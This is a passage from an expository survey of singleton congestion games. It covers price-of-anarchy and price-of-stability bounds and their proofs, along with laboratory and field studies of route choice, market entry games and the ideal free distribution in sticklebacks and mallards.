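The same idea works for longer paths of resources that start at an empty one. Caragiannis and colleagues prove by hand a bound of 2.0297 for paths of four resources. For longer paths, they used a computer program to find the best inequality, which gives a bound of 2.01239 for eight resources and 2.0120671 for fifteen. The paths that make these inequalities tight have loads 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, like the layers of the lower bound. The two bounds therefore agree to six decimal places, although nobody has derived the value from a closed formula.

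### When every player may use every resource

In symmetric games with linear costs, two players and two resources are enough to reach the worst ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost. One resource costs x at load x and the other costs 2x. If both players use the first, each has cost 2, and a player who moved to the second would also have cost 2, so this is an equilibrium with total cost 4. The optimum puts one player on each resource, for a total of 1 + 2 = 3. Lücking, Mavronicolas and colleagues proved in *A New Model for Selfish Routing* that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 for any number of players and resources.

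A short proof compares the loads n_r of any equilibrium with the loads o_r of an optimum. Some resources may be overloaded in the equilibrium (n_r > o_r) and others underloaded (n_s < o_s). The number of surplus players on the first kind equals the number of free places on the second, so we can pair them up. Since the surplus player on r does not want to move to s,

c_r(n_r) ≤ c_s(n_s + 1) ≤ c_s(o_s).

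The second step holds because s has at least one more user in the optimum than in the equilibrium. So the total cost of the surplus players and the users of the underloaded resources is at most the cost of the underloaded resources' users in the optimum. That leaves o_r players on every other resource, whose cost may be higher than in the optimum. If a resource's cost is a times its load, these players have a total cost of a · o_r · n_r, which is at most a · o_r² + a · n_r²/4. Adding these bounds gives C_eq ≤ C_opt + C_eq/4, so C_eq ≤ (4/3) · C_opt. The same bound holds if the cost also has a constant term.

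The older bound for players who each control a negligible share of the traffic is also 4/3. Fotakis, and independently Caragiannis and colleagues, proved that the two settings have the same price of anarchy for other classes of cost functions, including quadratic costs, where it is about 1.626. In general congestion games, the bound rises to 5/2 because each player who moves adds a whole unit of load. This doesn't raise the bound in symmetric singleton games, because the proof only moves players to resources that have fewer players in the equilibrium than in the optimum.

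Fotakis extends the bound to networks built by putting smaller networks side by side or adding a single link at one end, and shows that it fails if networks of any size can be joined end to end. It also fails if each player picks several resources. Bilò and Vinci report that the ratio can reach 1.3428, slightly above 4/3, when everyone picks any five resources. The best known upper bound for such games, however many resources each player picks, is 28/13, about 2.15.

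If the resources are also identical, every pure equilibrium is optimal because the loads differ by at most 1. Mixed equilibria can still be wasteful. *Total Latency in Singleton Congestion Games* (Gairing and Schoppmann, 2007) shows that their total cost is at most 2 − 1/m times the optimum when each of the m resources has a cost proportional to its load. For three resources this bound is 5/3, which the earlier example of three players choosing at random reaches.

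### Many players per resource

The trees and layers above have fewer players than resources. When many players share each resource, each player has less influence and equilibria are less wasteful. Suri, Tóth and Zhou proved that equilibria approach the optimum when there are many players per resource and the resources have comparable speeds, even if each player has a personal list of allowed resources.

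We can derive a bound of this kind from the summed equilibrium inequality. Let resource r have speed s_r, so that its cost is its load divided by s_r. The inequality becomes

C_eq ≤ sum of n_r · o_r / s_r + sum of o_r / s_r.

Let x be the square root of C_eq/C_opt, and let δ be the second sum divided by C_opt. As in the earlier proof for weighted players, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives x² ≤ x + δ, so x is at most 1 + δ and the ratio x² is at most 1 + 2δ. The second sum is at most n divided by the lowest speed. C_opt is at least n² divided by the sum of all speeds, again by Cauchy–Schwarz. Therefore

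C_eq/C_opt ≤ 1 + 2 · (m/n) · (average speed / lowest speed).

For 1,000 players and 10 equally fast resources, the cost of an equilibrium is at most 2 per cent above the optimum. If the average speed is instead ten times the lowest, the cost is at most 20 per cent above the optimum.

This argument needs costs proportional to the load. Suppose one resource costs x and the other always costs n, where n is the number of players. Putting all n players on the first resource is an equilibrium with total cost n², while an even split has total cost 3n²/4. The ratio is 4/3 for every even n, so having many players does not by itself bring the ratio close to 1. But the second cost function in this example changes with n. *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games* keeps polynomial cost functions fixed while the number of players grows, and proves that the ratio then tends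 to 1 in all congestion games. If all the polynomials have the same degree and the players have equal weight, the gap between the ratio and 1 shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

### Weighted players

With weighted players, personal lists and linear costs, the price of anarchy is about 2.618, the square of the golden ratio φ, as it is for general congestion games. As before, the social cost multiplies each player's cost by her weight. Caragiannis and colleagues proved this value with another tree, and Gairing and Schoppmann give a simpler example, a single chain.

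Let φ be the golden ratio. Player i has weight φ^i and may use resource i or resource i + 1. The cost of resource i is φ^(−2i) times its load, except that the last resource has the same cost function as the one before it. If every player uses her first resource, player i has cost φ^(−i). If any player but the last switched, she would join a player φ times as heavy as herself, so the load would be φ^i · (1 + φ) = φ^(i+2) and her cost would still be φ^(−i). The last player would be alone on either resource, so her cost would not change either. This assignment is therefore an equilibrium, and each player's cost multiplied by her weight is 1. If everyone used her second resource instead, this weighted cost would be 1/φ², or about 0.38, for all but the last player, whose weighted cost would still be 1. The total weighted cost of the equilibrium is 2.25 times that of this alternative with 10 players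 and 2.58 times with 100.

Letting every player use every resource lowers the bound from 5/2 to 4/3 when weights are equal. In *On the Impact of Singleton Strategies in Congestion Games*, Bilò and Vinci (2017) prove that it does not lower the bound when weights differ, for a wide class of cost functions that includes all polynomials. They construct a tree in which the players become lighter and the resources slower from one level to the next.

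For linear costs, seven branches per resource are enough to keep every player in place even when the whole tree is open to her. A resource on level i, counting from 1 at the top, costs (7/φ²)^(i−1) times its load. Each line from level i to level i + 1 represents a player of weight (φ/7)^i, who uses the upper resource in the equilibrium at a cost of φ^(2−i). Her cost would be the same one level down. Resources on higher levels cost at least φ times as much, and another resource on her own level would cost more because of her added weight. Two levels down, even an empty resource would cost her 2 per cent more than her current one, and resources further down would cost still more. Apart from the two ends of the tree, each level contributes φ² to the cost of the equilibrium and 1 to the cost of the optimum.

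This depends on the large differences in speed. For identical resources that everyone may use, Lücking and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy with weighted players is only 9/8. A game with three resources, two players of weight 3 and six of weight 1 reaches this ratio. In the equilibrium, the heavy players share one resource, and three light players use each of the others. The loads are 6, 3 and 3, so a heavy player who moved would still face a load of 6. The social cost is 36 + 9 + 9 = 54. If each heavy player shared a resource with one light player and the other four light players shared the third, all loads would be 4 and the cost would be 48.

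The exact price of anarchy is unknown for weighted players when resources are identical and each player has a personal list of allowed resources. Caragiannis and colleagues show that it is at least 5/2 and believe that this is the true value. The general upper bound is 2.618.

### Steeper costs

If costs are polynomials of degree d with nonnegative coefficients, restricted singleton games are again as inefficient as general congestion games. Gairing and Schoppmann extend the tree of Caragiannis and colleagues so that each resource in the top part has d + 1 branches, each in the next part has d, and so on down to chains. For d = 1, this is the binary tree with chains. They also extend the chain of weighted players by replacing φ with the solution of (x + 1)^d = x^(d+1).

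| Degree | Equal players, all resources open | Equal players, personal lists | Weighted players, with or without lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.5 | 2.62 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 9.58 | 9.91 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 41.5 | 47.8 |

The first column follows from the pairing proof for symmetric games, with the only change being a larger number in place of 1/4 in the last step. Letting every player choose any resource therefore matters far more when costs rise steeply, if the players have equal weights.

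### The highest cost

In a symmetric game with equal players, every equilibrium also minimizes the maximum cost, as the threshold test showed. This can fail when players have personal lists. In the layered game with 64 players, for example, the maximum cost is 4 in the equilibrium and 1 in the optimum.

Adding layers of the same kind can make the ratio as large as we like, but a ratio of L requires about e · L! resources, which is 65 for L = 4 and 9.9 million for L = 10.

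The growth cannot be much faster. Suppose each player has a resource to herself in the optimum, costs equal loads, and L players share a resource in some equilibrium. These L players have L different resources in the optimum. Each of those resources must have at least L − 1 users in the equilibrium, since otherwise the player who has it in the optimum would move there. Together they have at least L(L − 1) users, who also have different resources in the optimum, each with at least L − 2 users in the equilibrium. Continuing in this way gives at least L! players, so with n players the ratio is at most of order log n / log log n. A similar count works when the resources have different speeds. General congestion games can reach a ratio of order √n.

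Equilibria can be much more wasteful when both the players' weights and the resources' speeds differ. Take four resources with speeds 1/3, 1, 2 and 2, and three players with weights 1, 2 and 2, where player i may use resource i or i + 1. If each player uses her first resource, their costs are 3, 2 and 1, and none of them gains by moving. If each uses her second, every cost is 1. The largest cost is therefore 3 times as high in the equilibrium, and longer chains of this kind give a ratio of m − 1 with m resources.

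A similar problem arises when players choose at random, even if they may use every resource, because too many of them will probably pick the same one. Lücking and colleagues report that the expected maximum cost in a mixed equilibrium can exceed the optimum by a factor of order log m / log log m on identical resources and log m / log log log m on resources with different speeds.

### Players who choose once

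Sometimes players arrive one after another and cannot move later. If each picks the resource with the lowest cost on arrival, the result is still an equilibrium in a symmetric game with equal players. It may not be one when each player has a personal list of allowed resources, and the guarantee on total cost is then weaker. With linear costs, the total can be up to 2 + √5 (about 4.24) times the optimum. This upper bound was already known for general congestion games, and Bilò and Vinci show that singleton games reach it too.

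Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the worst-case ratio rises to 17/3, or about 5.67, if each player instead picks the resource that adds least to the social cost. On identical resources this rule coincides with the selfish one, and the worst ratio lies between 4 and 4.06. For weighted players the selfish rule has the higher worst ratio, at 7.46 compared with 5.83.

### The best equilibrium

In general congestion games with linear costs, even the best equilibrium can cost 1.577 times the optimum. For singleton games with equal players, this worst-case ratio, called the price of stability, is 4/3, whether or not players have personal lists. Caragiannis and colleagues credit Anshelevich and colleagues with the tight bounds for singleton games.

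The upper bound follows from the pairing proof for symmetric games, which uses the inequality c_r(n_r) ≤ c_s(n_s + 1) for an overloaded resource r and an underloaded resource s. With personal lists, an ordinary equilibrium may violate this inequality if no player on r is allowed to use s. But we can turn the equilibrium into the optimum by shifting players along chains from overloaded resources to underloaded ones. Shifting players along one chain from r to s changes the potential by c_s(n_s + 1) − c_r(n_r). If the equilibrium has the lowest potential, this change cannot be negative, so the inequality holds for the two ends of each chain and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

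For the lower bound, let the second resource in the two-player example cost slightly more than 2x. Then a player who is alone on it does better by switching, and the only equilibrium has both players on the first resource. On identical resources with a linear cost, the assignment with the lowest potential also has the lowest social cost, so the price of stability is 1.

For weighted players, Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games*, report an upper bound of 2 when costs are linear. For polynomial costs of degree d, they prove that the price of stability of singleton games is at least

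2^(d+1) / (e · (d + 1)),

which grows exponentially with d. For d = 10, it is about 68. With equal players, the pairing proof gives at most 3.5 for the same degree.

The game is a chain of players whose weights grow by a constant factor, and each player chooses between two neighbouring resources. The first player prefers her second resource whatever the others do. Once she is there, the second player prefers her own second resource, and so on to the end of the chain. Therefore, in the only equilibrium, every player uses her second resource.

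In this equilibrium, every player except the heaviest has a lower cost than if all had stayed on their first resources. The heaviest player ends up on a resource with a high fixed cost. For d = 10, with weights that grow by a factor of about 11/9, her cost is about 395 times what it would have been if everyone had stayed. She accounts for 2/11 of the social cost when everyone stays, so the social cost rises by a factor of about 72. A planner who can only propose equilibria cannot avoid this increase, because no other equilibrium of this game has a lower social cost.

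Christodoulou and colleagues also show that a planner can do better if players tolerate some disadvantage, because the optimum itself is stable when players move only if this would cut their cost by a factor of more than d + 1. If players tolerate only a much smaller factor, the exponential growth remains.

The table lists the bounds for linear cost functions when social cost is the sum of all players' costs. A range means the exact value is unknown.

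| Players | Resources open to each player | Cost functions | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | personal list | different | 5/2 | 4/3 |
| Equal | personal list | identical | about 2.012 | 1 |
| Equal | all | different | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Equal | all | identical | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted | personal list | different | about 2.618 | 4/3 to 2 |
| Weighted | personal list | identical | 2.5 to 2.618 | at most 2 |
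| Weighted | all | different | about 2.618 | 4/3 to 2 |
| Weighted | all | identical | 9/8 | at most 9/8 |

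## What people and animals do in such games

In a symmetric game with known, non-decreasing costs, the threshold test gives the equilibrium loads exactly, so experimenters can have people play the game and compare the observed loads with the predicted ones. The average loads may match the prediction even if individuals keep switching resources. Players who settle into an equilibrium may still earn far less in total than they could have.

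### Two roads

Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, asked groups of 18 people to choose between a main road and a side road 200 times in a row. With n_M players on the main road and n_S on the side road, the travel times are

t_M = 6 + 2n_M and t_S = 12 + 3n_S.

Each player earned 40 minus her travel time in every round, in an experimental currency called Taler.

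In equilibrium, 12 players use the main road and 6 use the side road, and both trips take 30. A player who switched to the side road would take 33, and one who switched to the main road would take 32. No other split is stable, but 18,564 assignments produce this one, because any 6 of the 18 players can take the side road.

The experimenters ran 12 sessions. In six, players learned only their own travel time after each round, and an average of 5.98 players took the side road. In the other six, they also learned the time on the other road, and the average was 6.06. The median was 6 in every session.

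However, the number of players on the side road kept fluctuating until the end, with a standard deviation between 1.5 and 1.9. On average, 4.8 players changed roads from one round to the next when they knew only their own travel times, and 4.3 when they knew the times on both roads. Selten and colleagues suggest that some players in the first condition switched just to find out how long the other road took.

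Selten and colleagues reject a mixed equilibrium as the explanation for these fluctuations. In that equilibrium, every player independently picks the main road with probability 58/85, so each player has the same expected time on both roads. The average number of players on the side road would then be 5.7, with a standard deviation of 1.98, which is not far from the data, but players would change roads 72 per cent more often than they did.

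About 44 per cent of the players clearly tended to change roads after a bad round. Another 14 per cent tended to change after a good one, which makes sense if they expected a fast road to attract a crowd. The rest showed no strong tendency either way. In every session, players who switched more often tended to earn less.

### Entering a market or staying out

In a market entry game, each of n players decides whether to enter a market of announced capacity c. Staying out gives a fixed payoff, while the payoff for entering falls as more players enter. This is a singleton congestion game with two resources, one of which has a constant cost.

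The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran an early version in the 1980s. In remarks that Bejarano and Shortle quote, he recalled that within a few trials the number of entrants was within 1 or 2 of the equilibrium, which "struck me as magical". Neither the data nor conversations with the players revealed any consistent strategies that explained this result.

Later experiments often used 20 players, with a payoff of 1 for staying out and 1 + 2(c − m) for entering, where m is the number of entrants. An entrant has no reason to leave if m is at most c. A player who stays out has no reason to enter if m is at least c − 1, since she would raise the number of entrants to at least c. So every pure equilibrium has c or c − 1 entrants.

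In *Market Entry Decisions In An Experimental Game Setting*, Seale and Olson (2001) had three groups play this game 100 times each. Every block of ten trials used the odd capacities from 1 to 19 in random order. The table combines the three groups' results for five of the capacities.

| Capacity | Entrants in equilibrium | Average entrants | Lowest and highest | Trials in equilibrium, out of 30 |
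|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 3.7 | 1 and 8 | 13 |
| 7 | 6 or 7 | 7.4 | 3 and 13 | 13 |
| 11 | 10 or 11 | 11.2 | 4 and 17 | 10 |
| 15 | 14 or 15 | 14.1 | 10 and 18 | 15 |
| 19 | 18 or 19 | 18.2 | 17 and 20 | 22 |

The averages are close to the prediction, but results in individual trials often differ from it. Over all ten capacities, the number of entrants was an equilibrium number in 141 of the 300 trials.

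Such averages do not require players to coordinate. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium for capacity 11, each player enters with probability 10/19. If twenty players did this independently, 10 or 11 would enter in about 34 per cent of trials, or about 10 trials out of 30, which matches the observed number. Yet individuals do not seem to randomise like this. In an earlier experiment by Amnon Rapoport, which Seale and Olson summarise, players followed fixed rules that differed widely from person to person. *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* also reports large individual differences that did not shrink with practice, although the totals fitted the equilibrium very well.

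The totals also stay close to equilibrium under several changes to the rules. In *Coordination, “Magic,” and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game* (1998), groups of 12 players converged quickly even when they did not know the payoff rule. In *An experimental study of coordination and learning in iterated two-market entry games*, Rapoport, Seale and Winter let players enter one of two markets or stay out, which makes three resources, and again found totals close to equilibrium.

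Equilibrium predicted behavior poorly in some other games. In *Tacit Coordination in a Decentralized Market Entry Game with Fixed Capacity*, Zwick and Rapoport (2002) studied a market that only a fixed number of firms could exploit profitably. Payoffs were therefore not linear in the number of entrants, and even the total number of players who entered did not converge to equilibrium.

Seale and Olson tested a rule that made entry more attractive once enough others had entered: entrants incurred a penalty unless there were at least ten of them. At capacities of 14 or more, the group always reached this threshold. At capacities of 10, 11 and 12, a few players entered in the first ten trials and lost money, and nobody entered again. When costs fall with the load over some range, a group can therefore keep leaving a resource empty even though many of its members could have profited by using it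 together.

### Whether individuals settle down

The number of entrants can be right in every round even if different players enter each time. In *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, Duffy and Hopkins (2004) point out that earlier experiments gave players little chance to settle into a lasting pure equilibrium. Some changed the capacity from trial to trial, so the set of entrants had to change too, and others lasted only 20 rounds.

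Their own experiment kept the game fixed for 100 rounds, with groups of six. Staying out paid $8, and entering paid 8 + 2(2.1 − m) dollars. In every pure equilibrium exactly two players enter and earn $8.20 each. If a third entered, all three would get $6.20. Three groups played under each of three conditions:

- Players knew only their own payoffs and did not know that they were playing against others.
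- Players knew the payoff rule and learned after each round how many had entered.
- Players also learned what each of the others, identified by number, had done.

In the third condition, one group reached a pure equilibrium in round 54 and another in round 85, and both stayed there until the end. The third group held one for only seven rounds. With less information, no group reached a lasting pure equilibrium. Groups whose players knew only their own payoffs moved towards one late in the session. In the groups that learned only the number of entrants, four of the six players still entered at least occasionally in the last 50 rounds.

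This difference is hard to explain with the learning models that Duffy and Hopkins tested, in which players respond to the payoffs they received or could have received. The models predict that play eventually reaches a pure equilibrium, but also that knowing who entered makes no difference. One possible explanation is that a player who sees the same two people enter every round expects them to continue and stays out. In the group that settled first, three players competed for the two places, which lowered all three players' payoffs, until one gave up.

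The evidence that individuals settle on one choice comes from only two small groups, which had unusually full information. Selten's players, who never learned who had chosen which road, were still switching roads after 200 rounds.

The total number of entrants can also match the equilibrium prediction when individual players' choices do not. In another of Seale and Olson's conditions, each player had her own entry fee, between 1 and 5. The number of entrants followed the capacity as closely as before. But players with the highest fee entered 204 times instead of the predicted zero, and those with the lowest fee entered 370 times instead of the predicted 680.

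### How much the players lose

In the two-road game, equilibrium costs almost nothing. It gives the group 180 Taler per round, compared with 181 at the optimum, which has 11 players on the main road and 7 on the side road. The fluctuations cost much more. With s players on the side road, the group earns

66s − 5s² − 36,

so its average earnings fall by five times the variance of s. With the observed averages and standard deviations, this gives about 164 Taler per round when players knew only their own times and 166 when they knew both. The mixed equilibrium would give 158. In efficiency, then, the players were closer to independent randomisation than to the pure equilibrium, even though their average loads matched the pure equilibrium almost perfectly. Their total travel time was still only about 3 per cent above the minimum.

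In market entry games, by contrast, the equilibrium itself is wasteful. With m entrants and capacity c, the group's total payoff is 20 + 2m(c − m), which is highest when entrants fill about half the capacity. At capacity 8, the group would earn 52 with four entrants but earns only 20 at the equilibrium with eight. The best possible payoff averages 4.3 per player and trial over the ten capacities from 1 to 19.

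In *The Value of Cheap-Talk and Costly Signals in Coordinating Market Entry Decisions*, Sundali and Seale gave players a chance to do better by letting them announce their intentions before each decision. Players earned about 1, roughly what they would have earned by always staying out. When announcements were free, players exaggerated, and only 60 per cent of those who announced entry went on to enter. When breaking one's word carried a small fine, 98 per cent did. The groups did not move towards the optimum in either case, and their totals were no closer to equilibrium than those of earlier groups that could not communicate.

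This is what the equilibrium condition predicts. If only four players enter at capacity 8, each of them earns 9 and everyone outside earns 1, so anyone outside would gain by entering. To keep entry that low, players would have to take turns entering and trust each other not to enter out of turn. Even Duffy and Hopkins's groups of six, who would have earned the most with a single entrant, showed no sign of taking turns.

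The size of this loss depends on whether it is measured in earnings or in costs. Subtracting every payoff at capacity 8 from 17 converts the game to one where staying out costs 16 and entering costs 2m. The total cost is then 320 with eight entrants and 288 at the optimum, a ratio of 1.11, within the bound of 4/3 for symmetric games with linear costs. The price of anarchy in costs can therefore be low even when the proportional loss in earnings is large.

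### Sticklebacks and ducks

Biologists use a version of this equilibrium, called the ideal free distribution, for animals that compete for food. Fretwell and Lucas introduced it around 1970. Each animal settles where it does best, given where the others are. The animals are "ideal" because they judge the sites correctly and "free" because none can keep another away.

If site r supplies F_r items of food per minute and n_r equally strong animals share them, each gets F_r/n_r items per minute. When all animals eat at the same rate, the number at each site is proportional to its food supply. For example, if six fish feed at the two ends of a tank and one end supplies twice as much food as the other, all eat equally fast when four are at the richer end and two at the poorer end. Any fish that moved would then eat less.

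The biologist Manfred Milinski ran an experiment of this kind with six sticklebacks in 1979. On average, the fish divided themselves between the two ends of the tank in proportion to the food supply. Milchtaich reads this as a pure Nash equilibrium, since no fish could have eaten faster by moving. But Harper (1982), in *Competitive Foraging in Mallards*, points out that Milinski did not record how much each fish ate. The average number of fish at each end does not show that every fish ate equally well, just as the average loads in the road experiment did not show that the drivers had stopped switching roads.

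Harper recorded individual intake for 24 of the 33 ducks on a lake in Cambridge. Two people threw pieces of bread at fixed intervals onto two sites 20 metres apart. When one site received twice as much bread as the other, the ideal free prediction for the poorer site was 11 ducks. After about 80 seconds, the average number there no longer differed significantly from 11, although individual trials levelled off at between 8 and 13 ducks.

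However, the ducks did not eat equally well. In 11 trials with all the bread at one site, six dominant birds took 59 per cent of it, compared with the 18 per cent they would have received from an equal split. The other ducks therefore had reason to consider which birds were at a site as well as how many, and they seem to have done so. When both sites received equal amounts of bread, the smaller flock tended to be even smaller if it contained more of the dominant birds.

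The prediction changes when competitors are unequal. If each animal's share of the food is proportional to its strength, the animals are weighted players. Suppose two sites supply equal amounts of food to two animals of strength 3 and six of strength 1. The total strength at the two sites is equal if each has one strong animal and three weak ones, or if one has both strong animals and the other has all six weak ones. Both assignments are equilibria, but the first puts 4 animals at each site and the second puts 2 at one and 6 at the other. The ideal free prediction for equal animals is 4 at each site, so the observed numbers can match it even though the animals are unequal, or differ from it even though the animals are in equilibrium.

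Milchtaich notes that researchers have observed such differences in sticklebacks, cichlids and goldfish as well as mallards. If the animals also prefer different foods or sites, there may be no pure equilibrium, as in his three-player counterexample.

We can learn little about efficiency from these experiments, because the group's total intake is the same however the animals divide themselves, as long as those at each site eat everything it supplies. Krivan, Cressman and Schneider (2008) describe a heated debate over whether animals follow the ideal free distribution outside the laboratory, but also cite strong support from studies in natural settings.

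### From the laboratory to roads and servers

Experimenters can calculate the equilibrium because they choose the costs. On a real road, an analyst has to estimate the costs, and a small error changes the prediction. Suppose someone watching the two-road game believed that each extra driver on the side road added 2 to the travel time there, instead of 3. She would expect 7 or 8 drivers on the side road, see 6, and conclude that the drivers were not in equilibrium. When observed loads do not match a prediction, the drivers may be out of equilibrium or the estimated costs may be wrong, and traffic counts alone are not enough to determine which.

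The laboratory games also leave out much of what drivers decide. The same 18 people faced the same choice every round, and they could not leave earlier or stay at home. Real drivers differ in how much they value their time, and most of their routes combine several roads. When the resources are servers, software often chooses among them by a rule an engineer has written. Students switching between two roads are poor evidence of how such software behaves, and the convergence results for particular rules are more relevant.

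Market entry also looks less orderly when skill matters. Pogrebna and Schade (2009), in *Innovation, Entry into Multiple Markets and Unobserved Heterogeneity*, report that Camerer and Lovallo found coordination failures among people who chose to take part because they thought they were more skilled than others. In the games with 20 interchangeable players, nobody could overestimate their skill relative to the others.
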